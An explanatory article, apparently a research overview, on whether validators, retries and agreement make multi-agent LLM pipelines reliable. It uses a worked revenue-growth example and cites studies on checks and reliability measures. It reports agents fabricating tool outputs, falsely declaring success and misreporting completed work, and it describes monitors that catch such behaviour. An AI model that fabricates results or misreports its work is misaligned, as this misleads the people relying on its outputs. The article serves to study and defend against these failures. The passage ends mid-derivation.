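# Do retries, result checks and agreement among AI agents make their answers more reliable?

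## What is a self-correcting pipeline of agents, and how is its reliability measured?

A self-correcting pipeline of agents is a system that divides a task among several AI programs, checks their output, and repeats part of the work when a check fails. Companies build such pipelines to write software, handle customer requests and extract figures from documents. The programs make mistakes, and designers add checks and repeats in the hope of catching enough of them that people can rely on the final answer. Judging whether this works requires knowing how the pipeline operates and which measure of reliability is being used, because common measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

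### The parts of the loop

Each agent is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model generates its output piece by piece and chooses each piece partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. The model by itself only produces text, so developers let it act by giving it tools, which are functions that search a database, fetch a document or do a calculation. The model writes a request in an agreed format (a tool call), and an ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

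An agent is a language model that works in a loop until it gives an answer. *BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes the carmaker's framework for automating business tasks, which splits each turn of the loop into a thought, an action and an observation. In the thought, the model reasons about what it needs. The action names a tool and its input. The observation is the tool's result, which should come from outside the model.

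In a pipeline, agents have different jobs. A worker produces a result, and a validator accepts or rejects it. The validator may be another model, a program, a software test or a proof checker. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or a plain program, assigns the steps, receives the verdicts and decides what to run again. In the BMW framework, a planner breaks the user's request into small tasks and records which of them depend on which, and a coordinator runs them. A verifier then compares the final result with the original request and returns true or false, and if it returns false, the workflow goes back to planning.

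### A pipeline that computes revenue growth

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a fictional US company's revenue grew from the first quarter of 2025 to the fourth. The company's true quarterly revenues are $200 million, $210 million, $220 million and $240 million, so the right answer is 20%. One worker retrieves the company's filings. Another extracts the revenue figure from each, with its unit and period. A third computes the growth.

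Companies file a quarterly report for each of the first three quarters of the fiscal year but need not file one for the fourth, according to *Form 10-Q, for quarterly and transition reports* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. To get fourth-quarter revenue, the pipeline therefore has to fetch the annual report as well, read off the full-year revenue of $870 million, and subtract the $630 million from the first three quarters.

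The validator can check whether each figure matches the filing (correctness), whether all four quarters are there (completeness), and whether the workers ran the required steps in the required order (adherence to the workflow). *DynAMO* (2026), which describes a system of agents for managing industrial equipment, uses similar categories in its evaluation, scoring data accuracy, task completion and the sequence of agents separately.

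The order of steps matters even when the answer is right. An agent might produce "20%" from a half-remembered news story without opening a filing, and the analyst would have no grounds for trusting it next quarter. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, includes checks that an agent made certain tool calls with certain inputs. A validator can also step in earlier. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) argue for rejecting a tool call whose preconditions do not hold, even if its format is valid. In the revenue pipeline, this would stop the agent from calculating growth before the annual report has arrived.

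These checks need different information, and a design that helps one can prevent another. Crawford and colleagues hide the plan and the intermediate results from their verifier to avoid biasing it. This is sensible when the verifier is judging the answer, but it also prevents the verifier from confirming that the steps were carried out.

### Four ways it can go wrong

The most visible fault is a timeout. The filing server does not respond within the time limit, and the tool returns an error that any program can detect.

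A missing quarter is harder to notice. The retrieval worker looks for four quarterly reports, finds three, and passes them on. The computing worker compares the third quarter with the first and reports growth of 10%. Every figure it used is correct. To catch the omission, the validator needs a list of the reports that should be present, and such lists go out of date when reporting rules change. For example, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) discusses a proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to let firms choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports.

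Real filings contain unit errors before any agent processes them. A staff note reproduced by XBRL US (2025) mentions a company that reported the market value of its publicly held shares as $78 million in the readable document but as $78 in the machine-readable data. The SEC's *Scaling Errors Between Entity Common Stock Shares Outstanding and Common Stock Shares* (2020) describes share counts with three extra zeros. If the extraction worker adds three zeros to the annual total alone, the computed growth exceeds 400,000% and a crude range check will stop it. If it adds three zeros to the revenue figures in every report, the factor cancels and the computed growth is still 20%. A validator that checks only the final percentage will accept that result, even though every revenue figure is a thousand times too large.

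The fourth fault is an invented tool result. The extraction tool returns an empty record for the annual report, and the worker writes down a full-year revenue of $866 million as though the tool had supplied it. The resulting growth figure of 18% is plausible and well formatted, but false. Only a comparison with the filing or the log of tool outputs reveals the error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests for this behaviour with eight types of tool failure, including timeouts and empty results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) distinguishes confident fabrication, where the agent asserts a specific wrong answer, from honest failure, where it reports that the information is unavailable. The pipeline can deal with an honest failure because the agent has reported it.

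### What the orchestrator can do after a rejection

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes treating a validator's rejection like any other error signal. The orchestrator infers what kind of failure occurred, picks a response, and tracks how much of its budget it has used. It can therefore act on wrong results that ordinary monitoring would record as successes.

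The simplest response is a retry, in which the orchestrator runs the failed step again from its inputs and the worker does not build on the rejected result. A retry may succeed after a timeout, but it does not help when the fault persists. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, every call deliberately returns the same failure, so retrying can never obtain the value. Re-running the extraction on the same three reports would not find the missing quarter either, so the orchestrator has to go back to retrieval and ask for the annual report. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a multi-agent system for analysing open data whose orchestrator retries after temporary failures and re-examines earlier stages when mismatches persist.

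In a revision, the worker gets its existing result back and is asked to change it, with or without feedback on what is wrong. An example of useful feedback is "The annual total is a thousand times too large; check the unit." The drawback of revision is that the worker starts from its own mistake.

The orchestrator can also ask other agents, and either take the answer most of them reach separately (a majority vote) or let them read one another's reasons and answer again (a debate). It can instead stop and report failure, which is the right response if the annual report is not available anywhere. A pipeline without that option has to submit an answer anyway.

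### The measures

Accuracy is the share of runs that end in a correct answer, and measuring it depends on what the grader checks. Anthropic separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of things afterwards. An agent can announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, therefore compares the final database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

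If the revenue pipeline answers a question correctly in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three runs is correct is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Researchers call this coverage and write it as pass@3. The chance that all three runs are correct is 0.8³, or 51.2%. Yao and colleagues introduced this second measure, written pass^3 ("pass hat three"), for work such as customer service, where every customer expects the right treatment.

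The gap is large enough to reverse a conclusion about reliability. Suppose pipeline A has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, while pipeline B always answers the same four out of every five questions correctly and always fails on the other one.

| Measure | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Coverage in three runs (pass@3) | 99.2% | 80% |
| Success on all three runs (pass^3) | 51.2% | 80% |

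A is the better choice for someone who needs one good answer and can recognise it, while B is better for someone who will run the pipeline every quarter and act on whatever it produces. Retrying can improve the results from A but wastes money with B.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, criticize agent testing in general for this, because mean accuracy does not distinguish an agent that consistently fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They measure the difference with a consistency score, (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. A scores 0.36 and B scores 1. An agent that fails every time would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Their full scheme also covers robustness (whether performance holds when tools time out or a date format changes), predictability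 and the severity of failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a simpler distinction, with average success as the measure of capability and the share of tasks solved in every run as the measure of reliability.

In practice nobody knows the 80% in advance. Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count c successes, and look at all possible groups of k runs. The share of groups that contain only successes estimates pass^k:

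pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Coverage is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures, and both figures are averages across tasks. Eight successes in ten runs give a pass^3 of 56/120, or 46.7%, and a pass@3 of 100%, because every group of three runs includes at least one success. Ten runs of a single task give only a rough estimate of either number.

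Another weakness of coverage as a measure of a whole pipeline is that it counts a correct result even if nobody picks it, while the analyst receives only one answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, therefore multiplies the chance that a correct candidate exists by the chance that the validator selects it. The chance of selection depends on the validator's true acceptance rate, which is the share of correct results it accepts, and its false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong results it accepts.

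A validator in the revenue pipeline might have a true acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 30%. Out of 100 results, 80 are correct, and the validator accepts 72 of those and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. If the pipeline abstains after every rejection, the analyst gets 78 answers, of which 72 (92.3%) are correct.

The validator lowered accuracy from 80% to 72% if an abstention counts as a failure, as it does for Iyengar, but it also cut the number of wrong answers reaching the analyst from 20 to 6. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, the validator raises the total score when c exceeds 8/14, or about 0.57. For a growth figure that goes into an investment decision, c is surely higher than that. A system that may abstain should be judged on both the accuracy of the answers it gives and the share of questions it answers, because otherwise it could score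 100% by answering one easy question and refusing the rest.

Iyengar calls this 92.3% the precision ceiling. It equals tp / (tp + f(1 − p)), where p is the worker's accuracy, t is the true acceptance rate and f is the false acceptance rate. If these rates stay the same on every attempt, retries can replace abstentions with answers, but the share of answers that are correct stays at 92.3%.

Rabanser and colleagues average the measures into an overall score but leave out safety, because an average would hide rare catastrophes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps every measure separate and recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Separate figures are more useful for pipelines with checks and retries, since a validator can improve one measure while worsening another, as in the example just given.

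### Why the budget has to match

A pipeline with several workers, validators and retries uses far more computation than one agent that answers once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for auditing comparisons between the two, notes that a team of K agents working for T rounds makes about K × T model calls, while the single agent makes one. A single agent also tends to improve with more attempts or longer reasoning, so if the team does better, the extra computation may be the whole explanation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) raises the same objection to many reported gains, and *AI Agents That Matter* calls for agent evaluations in general to control for cost.

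In an invented example, one agent answers 80% of questions correctly in a single run, a team answers 88%, and one agent with the team's computing budget answers 90%. Extra computation therefore adds 10 points and working as a team takes away 2, which leaves the team 8 points ahead of the single run.

A matched budget lets the single agent use as much computation as the team. Matching the number of calls isn't enough, because some calls process more text than others. Three agents that debate for two rounds make six calls, but in the second round each agent also reads the other two agents' answers. If an answer makes up half the text in an ordinary call, the debate uses as much text as nine independent attempts under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, so a single agent matched on total text should get nine attempts.

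*PACE* lists six resources: reasoning text, total text, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to tools and validators. No comparison can equalise all six, so researchers have to declare which ones they match before they see the results. For the revenue pipeline, access to tools and validators needs the most attention, because if the team has a program that compares each figure with the filing and the single agent does not, the experiment measures the value of that program.

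A team of agents can be judged against a baseline even if the two didn't use exactly equal resources. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a team gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the declared resources as the team did. The gain is ruled out if a baseline used no more than the team and did at least as well. If a team beats a lone agent that had a tenth of its budget, neither condition is met, and whether teamwork helped remains undetermined.

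## Which checks on tool results catch errors?

A check can catch an error only if it compares the result with something the result contradicts. A format rule compares the result with a template, a file inspection with a list of what should exist, and a replay with the original data. Unit tests and proofs check the program that produced the result, while a model judge can use only what its prompt contains. The table lists the checks from most to least mechanical and shows which would catch the four faults in the revenue pipeline.

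| Check | Server times out | One quarter missing | All revenues a thousand times too large | Annual revenue invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and schema rules | Yes | If the schema requires four quarters | No | No |
| File inspection | Yes | If the list of expected reports is right | No | If the tool saves its own output |
| Replay against the filings | Yes | If the reference covers all four quarters | Yes | Yes |
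| Unit tests of the code | If a test simulates it | If a test simulates it | If a test uses a filing with known figures | No |
| Proof checker | If the proved property covers it | If the proved property covers it | If the proved property covers it | No |
| Model judge | Yes | If it notices the gap | If its prompt includes the filings | If its prompt includes the tool log |

### Format and schema rules

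A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the type of value in each. The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a framework for tool calling, applies three such rules to a tool call: the tool must exist, the argument names must match the tool's definition and include every required argument, and every value must have the right data type. Rules like these take almost no compute to run, and they address a common problem. Mulian and colleagues at IBM attribute nearly 38% of the task failures they observed in production agent systems to parsing problems, such as malformed records and missing fields.

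A well-formed record can still contain a wrong number. The invented $866 million passes a format check, and so does a revenue figure with three extra zeros. Requiring a value for every quarter would expose the missing report, but it might also lead a worker to guess the missing value.

Enforcing an output format can prevent an agent from using its tools, a fault that other checks are meant to catch. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents that extract values from technical datasheets, reports that this happened during its own development. The developers forced the output into a fixed schema to guarantee well-formed answers. With Qwen, an open-weight model, the restriction applied from the start of the output and blocked the marker that begins a tool call. Qwen then answered every question without opening a datasheet. Its values happened to be right and passed the check, so the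 problem was visible only in the log of tool calls.

Some rules also test the content. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) presents SilentGuard, which looks for replies that a tool marks as successful although they do not answer the request, for instance because the tool ignored a filter or capped a total. Some of its checks hold for any tool that filters correctly. For example, a request for 2025 filings should not return one from 2024. SilentGuard derives other checks from past replies, such as the usual range of a value or its relation to another value. If a pattern held in all n clean examples, SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), so 18 examples give 5%. A rule that annual revenue should be roughly four times quarterly revenue would still miss an error that added three zeros to every figure.

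### Inspecting the files a step should have produced

An agent's own report is weak evidence that a step has finished properly. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-step pipeline that turns raw DNA sequencing data into a panel of genetic markers, and tests it on samples from 476 crayfish. The pipeline runs on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Before a step, an ordinary program counts the input files to work out how many outputs there should be. Afterwards, it checks that the outputs exist, are not empty and have the right basic structure. If the files pass, the pipeline moves on, even if the agent has reported failure.

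In 16 runs with 169 step executions, this program overruled the agent 15 times. Nine times the agent had reported failure although its output was valid, and six times it had used up its 200 tool calls on work that was already complete. All 15 overrides kept good results, which the team estimates saved 4.6 hours of computing. They are evidence that the program increases the share of good results that are accepted, but they don't measure how many bad results it stops.

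Guo and colleagues tested the inspection by planting faults. It caught 39 of 87, or 45%, and in a separate test on corrupted files it gave the wrong verdict in 14 of 35 cases. It reliably spotted empty and missing files but missed some that broke off mid-line or had the wrong format. A comparison with stored reference outputs did much better on numerical errors, catching all 12 well-formed files that contained wrong numbers. They run that comparison offline, so it does not protect a live run. In another test, when they switched the inspection off and gave the agent a corrupt file, the agent substituted the wrong file and reported success.

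A pipeline can build the list of expected reports from its data, so developers don't have to write it by hand. *NeuroPilot* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for processing brain scans, lists every type of scan that appears anywhere in a study, because a list based on one participant could omit types that only some participants have. After converting the files, the system flags any type that has disappeared. A revenue pipeline could do the same with a company's earlier filings, which would show an annual report each year where a developer might expect a fourth quarterly report.

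An agent can have the right files and still use them in the wrong step. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) convert written instructions into steps that list which results they read and write, and they check each result before later steps can use it. On 488 problems from 11 kinds of professional workflow, this raised the success rate by 28 percentage points compared with giving the agent the original text. The checks account for only part of that gain, because the conversion also splits up complicated steps and gives each agent less to read. The converted workflow needs checking too, since a language model produces it, and success fell by 16 percentage points without that validation.

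### Replaying tool calls against a reference

Where a tool gives the same output for the same input, a validator can work out what the agent should have received and compare. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, built such a validator for simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools and applied it to 33,583 recorded runs. It contains no language model. It has four components:

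- **Tools:** the agent ran every required call, in the required order where order matters.
- **Parameters:** the calls that ran had the right arguments, such as the right city and date.
- **State:** any changes to stored data, such as a new appointment, are the ones the user asked for.
- **Answer:** the required values are present, and every value of a checked type, such as a temperature or a price, agrees with what the correct call returns.

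A run has to pass every check. For the revenue pipeline, it would have to fetch the annual report, request the right company and year, and give figures that match the filings. A run with any of the four faults would fail.

Gurram compared the validator with three human annotators, who had labelled 100 runs. The validator could score 85 of these, and it matched the annotators' majority verdict on 67. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53, compared with 0.85 to 0.95 among the annotators themselves. The validator looks mediocre on these numbers alone.

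Gurram checked each of the 18 disagreements between the validator and the annotators against the replayed tool outputs, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four, it had correctly refused a request, for example to book a slot that was already taken, and the annotators marked it wrong because their reference text assumed that the booking had gone ahead. The annotators were consistent because they all lacked the same information. Their reference texts were descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", with no temperature to compare.

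The 16-to-0 result is less independent than it looks because one adjudicator settled the cases using the same replayed outputs that the validator relies on. It shows that people without the tool outputs are a poor standard for judging tool use, but it doesn't establish the validator's error rate. Gurram also developed some of the rules while looking at parts of the same data. References can also be wrong. The benchmark's stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, so Gurram derived the correct calls from the request instead.

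#### Invented tool results

In the recorded runs, agents also reported the output of tools that never ran, at rates between 0% and 42.5% depending on the model. These are lower bounds because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that model judges flagged. The software around the model was largely responsible. In 462 of the 469 runs in this test where proprietary models obtained no tool output, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before carrying out the request. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native tool interface. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping the model's output after each tool call and supplying the real result before it can continue.

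Gurram's 13 models date from 2023 to 2025 and include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the rates are no guide to current models. Agents still fabricate, however. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, from November 2026, reports that four agents ended 6% to 26% of runs by confidently presenting made-up information when their tools returned faulty data. A monitor that checked the agents' claims against structured tool outputs, and told them what to correct, reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the rate of correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3%.

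#### One wrong argument

Gurram also measured what happens when a valid-looking mistake reaches a tool. The test software intercepted the agent's first tool call and swapped one argument for another of the right type, such as Manchester for London. The agent could not prevent this, but it could notice that the reply concerned the wrong city and call the tool again. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, one with the swap and one without, the swap raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the agent's calls had no format errors, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents seldom recovered, and in 157 of the 286 runs where the swap turned a right answer wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

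The measured effect depended heavily on the checker. When a panel of three model judges checked the same 1,085 pairs, errors rose by only 2.5 points. The judges had the task descriptions but not the correct values, and they marked about two thirds of the answers wrong with or without the swap. Under a crude word-matching rule, errors fell by 3.2 points, because a weather report for the wrong city still shares words with the description. An earlier version of the paper used the judges and reported an effect of 3.4 points. A team that used such judges to decide whether to check arguments would probably have decided not to.

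### Recording where each number came from

Most pipelines have no complete set of correct outputs to replay, but they can still require every reported number to have a recorded source (provenance). *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) applies this rule to agents that analyse X-ray telescope data. A program accepts a number in a report only if the number appears in the saved output of an approved tool or in the user's request, or if the report gives its location in a published paper. Web pages, failed tool calls and the output of commands that an agent wrote itself do not count as sources.

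This would stop the invented $866 million. In Zhou's tests with weaker models, the pipeline recovered 12 of 14 published measurements and reported the other two as not measured, because no approved tool could compute them. In one of those runs, an agent computed both values by hand, but the final report still left them out.

Provenance shows where a number came from, but Zhou states explicitly that this does not make the number correct. If the extraction tool adds three zeros to every revenue figure, each inflated figure still has valid provenance. So does the 10% growth rate that an approved tool calculates from an incomplete set of reports. The program checks only that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, so an agent could report third-quarter revenue as fourth-quarter revenue and pass. It does not check the text at all for numbers from published papers.

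A careless version of the rule can do worse than withholding answers at random. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number that no tool had returned, or if the agent had made two tool or format errors. List numbering and parts of dates often triggered the number rule. On 475 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 186 answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, but the same number of tasks chosen at random would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. The monitor did reduce the number of wrong answers, but only because it let fewer answers through.

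### Unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected result. For the revenue pipeline, a developer could run the extraction code on a filing with known figures and catch the extra zeros. The test would not help if the worker ignored the code and wrote its own number.

Zhou's experiment with planted defects shows how much automatic checks depend on the choice of tests. The agents in this pipeline write new analysis tools, and each tool must pass seven automatic checks. These include running the tests twice to see whether the outcome is the same, scanning the text for phrases that often accompany invented data, and confirming that the tool's output goes into the record. Zhou inserted two versions of each of four errors, including a reversed sign and a confusion of degrees with radians. The checks stopped all four when the accompanying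 tests exposed the error, and none when the tests missed it. The checks also caught two of nine defects that consisted of empty or otherwise useless tests.

An agent can also test its own product before declaring it finished. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents running on models including DeepSeek-V3.2 built three-dimensional objects with design software. Agents that answered in one go declared success in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 98 of those objects (64%) met the specification. In 22 cases, the object was a valid shape that the software could display but didn't meet the specification. When agents had to measure the object before declaring success, such cases fell to five. These agents declared success less often, 126 times, but about 121 of those declarations (96%) were correct, so the gain didn't come only from caution. They could also keep working on the object, so the comparison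 doesn't separate the effect of the check from that of the extra attempts.

### Proof checkers

A test covers only the inputs somebody chose, while a proof can cover every input of a given kind. A program called a proof checker verifies each logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs suits language models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense. The checker is itself a small, verified program, so an agent has very little chance of getting an invalid proof accepted.

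Formal verification used to be impractical for most software because writing the proofs took too much work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many varied inputs and check whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved in about 180 million lines.

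The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, they guarantee that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but a function could still return the wrong number. OpenNET also describes a proof of a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows its published standard. That proof was possible because the standard already specified what the code should do.

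A developer of the revenue pipeline could prove that the program correctly returns the growth from the first entry to the last for any list of positive revenues. If the list lacked the fourth quarter, the program would return 10%, which is consistent with the proof. To rule this out, the developer would have to state that the list must include all four quarters. Even then, a proof about the program can't show that the figures match the filings.

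The statement of the theorem therefore needs its own check. When Anthropic had a team of agents write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof checker Lean verified the reasoning, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, a standard library of formal mathematics. Few business tasks have a trusted statement to compare against.

### Judgement by another model

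A model judge can assess properties that nobody has written as rules. The one in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) receives a tool's result, the plan step that called for it and the tool's schema. It decides whether the result achieves the step's purpose, whether the arguments fit the user's request, whether the call ran without errors, and whether it respected limits such as access permissions. Such a judge could well catch that a calculation of annual growth used only three reports, but it could not catch that $866 million should be $870 million, because neither the schema nor the plan contains the correct figure.

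Judges are also sensitive to the wording of their prompts. In Gurram's study, their agreement with the human majority ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of model and prompt. Tuning a judge to match the human annotators would have trained it to accept invented results.

*AgentFixer*, by Mulian and colleagues, combines rules with model judges, which make up most of its 15 tools. The tools examine each agent's instructions, inputs and outputs, and two of them check whether parts of the process are consistent with one another. One uses text matching to find information that an agent received but shortened, altered or replaced in its output. It would catch the error if the extraction worker passed on $240 million and the next worker wrote $240 billion. The other is a model judge that looks for actions that contradict the agent's stated reasoning. These checks need no reference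 answer, but they miss an error that entered before the first comparison and stayed the same throughout.

The team applied the tools to 24 tasks that IBM's agent system carried out with GPT-4o, Mistral Medium and Llama 4. They report detection rates of 64% to 88% but note that many of the problems were minor and did not make the task fail. A pipeline that re-ran every flagged step would mostly repeat work. The flags were more useful for diagnosis. After the developers rewrote the agents' instructions, coverage in three runs on 204 web tasks rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 and from 35% to 42% with Mistral. These are modest gains on models that are now old, and they came from people repairing the system between runs.

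Zhou's reviewer reads the code of each new tool, the instructions for writing it and the results of the automatic checks. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from a different provider than the model that wrote the code, since a model from the same family might have the same blind spots. Of the 65 planted defects, 47 passed the automatic checks. The reviewer rejected 46 of those, so the two stages together stopped 64 of 65. It gave the planted defect as its reason in 44 of the 46 rejections.

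The reviewer also raised many false alarms. Zhou submitted 69 changes without planted defects, all of which passed the automatic checks, and the reviewer rejected 40 of them, a true acceptance rate of 42%. Most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or the code, so some of these rejections were arguably deserved. Eight models tried in the same role caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 changes without planted defects. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most of these changes. How much harm false rejections do depends on how many retries the pipeline allows, and Zhou's allows five submissions per tool.

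### Planted and natural errors

Zhou's score of 64 out of 65 depends on the mix of defects, which Zhou chose, so it does not show that the pipeline stops 98% of the errors its agents make. Fifteen of the defects were wrong results that the tests missed. The reviewer caught all 15, but 11 of them came from objections that the reviewing agent had raised during earlier work, so it had already shown it could find errors of that kind. Natural errors that it missed during that work could not enter the collection this way.

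The real analyses contain at least one such error. In a survey of 29 observations, the pipeline found a strong correlation between the polarization of X-rays and the share of high-energy radiation. It had not corrected for gas that absorbs low-energy X-rays, and it did not detect the problem. The omission made the radiation in two observations of one X-ray source look more energetic than it was, which contributed to the correlation. The fault lay in the choice of analysis, so it could have occurred even if every number had a valid source and every tool worked as specified.

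Chen and colleagues had a similar experience with brain scans. They planted defects in 400 adult scans, and their quality checks caught 81% to 98% of them, depending on the processing stage and the severity of the defect. The checks flagged none of the 100 intact scans. In a separate study of infants, however, the pipeline misaligned images from one scanner, and the resulting brain-connection data passed the automatic checks at that stage. The planted defects had included misalignment, but those scans came from adults and went through a different check.

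Planting defects is a good way to compare two validators or to test whether a check works at all, because the right verdict is known in advance. To estimate how many natural errors get through, people have to examine a random sample of all the results the pipeline accepted.

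## How much does re-running a failed step help when the check is imperfect?

A retry helps when the next attempt may turn out differently and the validator can recognise the better result. Both conditions usually hold after a timeout. But a worker that misreads the unit in a filing may well misread it again, and a validator that missed the error once is likely to miss it again.

### Passing and persistent faults

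Servers report many temporary faults with standard codes, such as 503 (temporarily unavailable) and 429 (too many requests). The server has not carried out the request, so the agent can wait and send it again. If the 503 persists, or the server has renamed a field that the request uses, an identical retry fails every time. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) planted both temporary and lasting faults in simulated billing, email and deployment services and tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents handled these clearly labelled errors well, repeating an action by mistake in only 0.4% of runs with these errors.

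A wrong answer comes with no error code, so only repeated runs can show whether the failure is temporary. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured success rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, helped little because it tends to fail on the same problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent.

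How much a retry helps also depends on whether the worker sees its failed attempt. Many agents reread the record of a failed attempt before trying again. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the effect as a higher error rate per step after a failure. Suppose a task has ten steps and the worker gets each one wrong 2% of the time. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If the record of the failure raises the error rate to 5%, the second attempt succeeds only 60% of the time. The orchestrator can avoid this by restarting the worker with only the original inputs.

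### Steps that must not run twice

The revenue pipeline only reads filings, so repeating a step just uses more computation. Retries are riskier if the pipeline also emails the growth figure to clients or pays a data supplier. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) point out in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that if a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a retry pays twice. The agent sees the same timeout whether the server did nothing, finished the job or is still working on it.

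One remedy is to undo completed steps when a later one fails. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, borrow this approach from database design and pair every action with a compensating action. In their example, a trip needs a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order, and plans again. However, a cancellation may carry a fee, and the system can't unsend an email. Chang and Geng tried their system on four planning problems with models from early 2025. These tests illustrate the design but don't measure how reliably agents undo their actions.

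Another remedy is for the agent to check whether the action went through before retrying it, for example by looking at the list of payments and paying again only if the payment is missing. Li found that six frontier models did this so consistently that they duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where the confirmation had been lost. But when the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then both requests went through.

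Li proves that checking whether a request has taken effect cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Until a slow request takes effect, the agent cannot tell it from one that will never arrive, so any agent that eventually resends a lost request will also resend one that is slow enough. Waiting before checking works well if the limit is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

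A run-once guarantee from the server works better. The agent attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to its request, and a server that receives the same key again returns the original outcome without repeating the action. Offering these keys for every action that needed one cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agent has to reuse the key when it retries. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the key produced a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key.

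Automatic retries can duplicate actions where these guarantees are missing. When Li added common client software that resends failed requests before the model sees the error, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something, so a validator that checks only the agent's report will usually miss the duplicate.

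### The chance of success after several attempts

Now take a step that is safe to repeat, with worker accuracy p, true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f as before. A single attempt produces an accepted correct result with probability a and an accepted result of any kind with probability s:

a = tp

s = a + f(1 − p)

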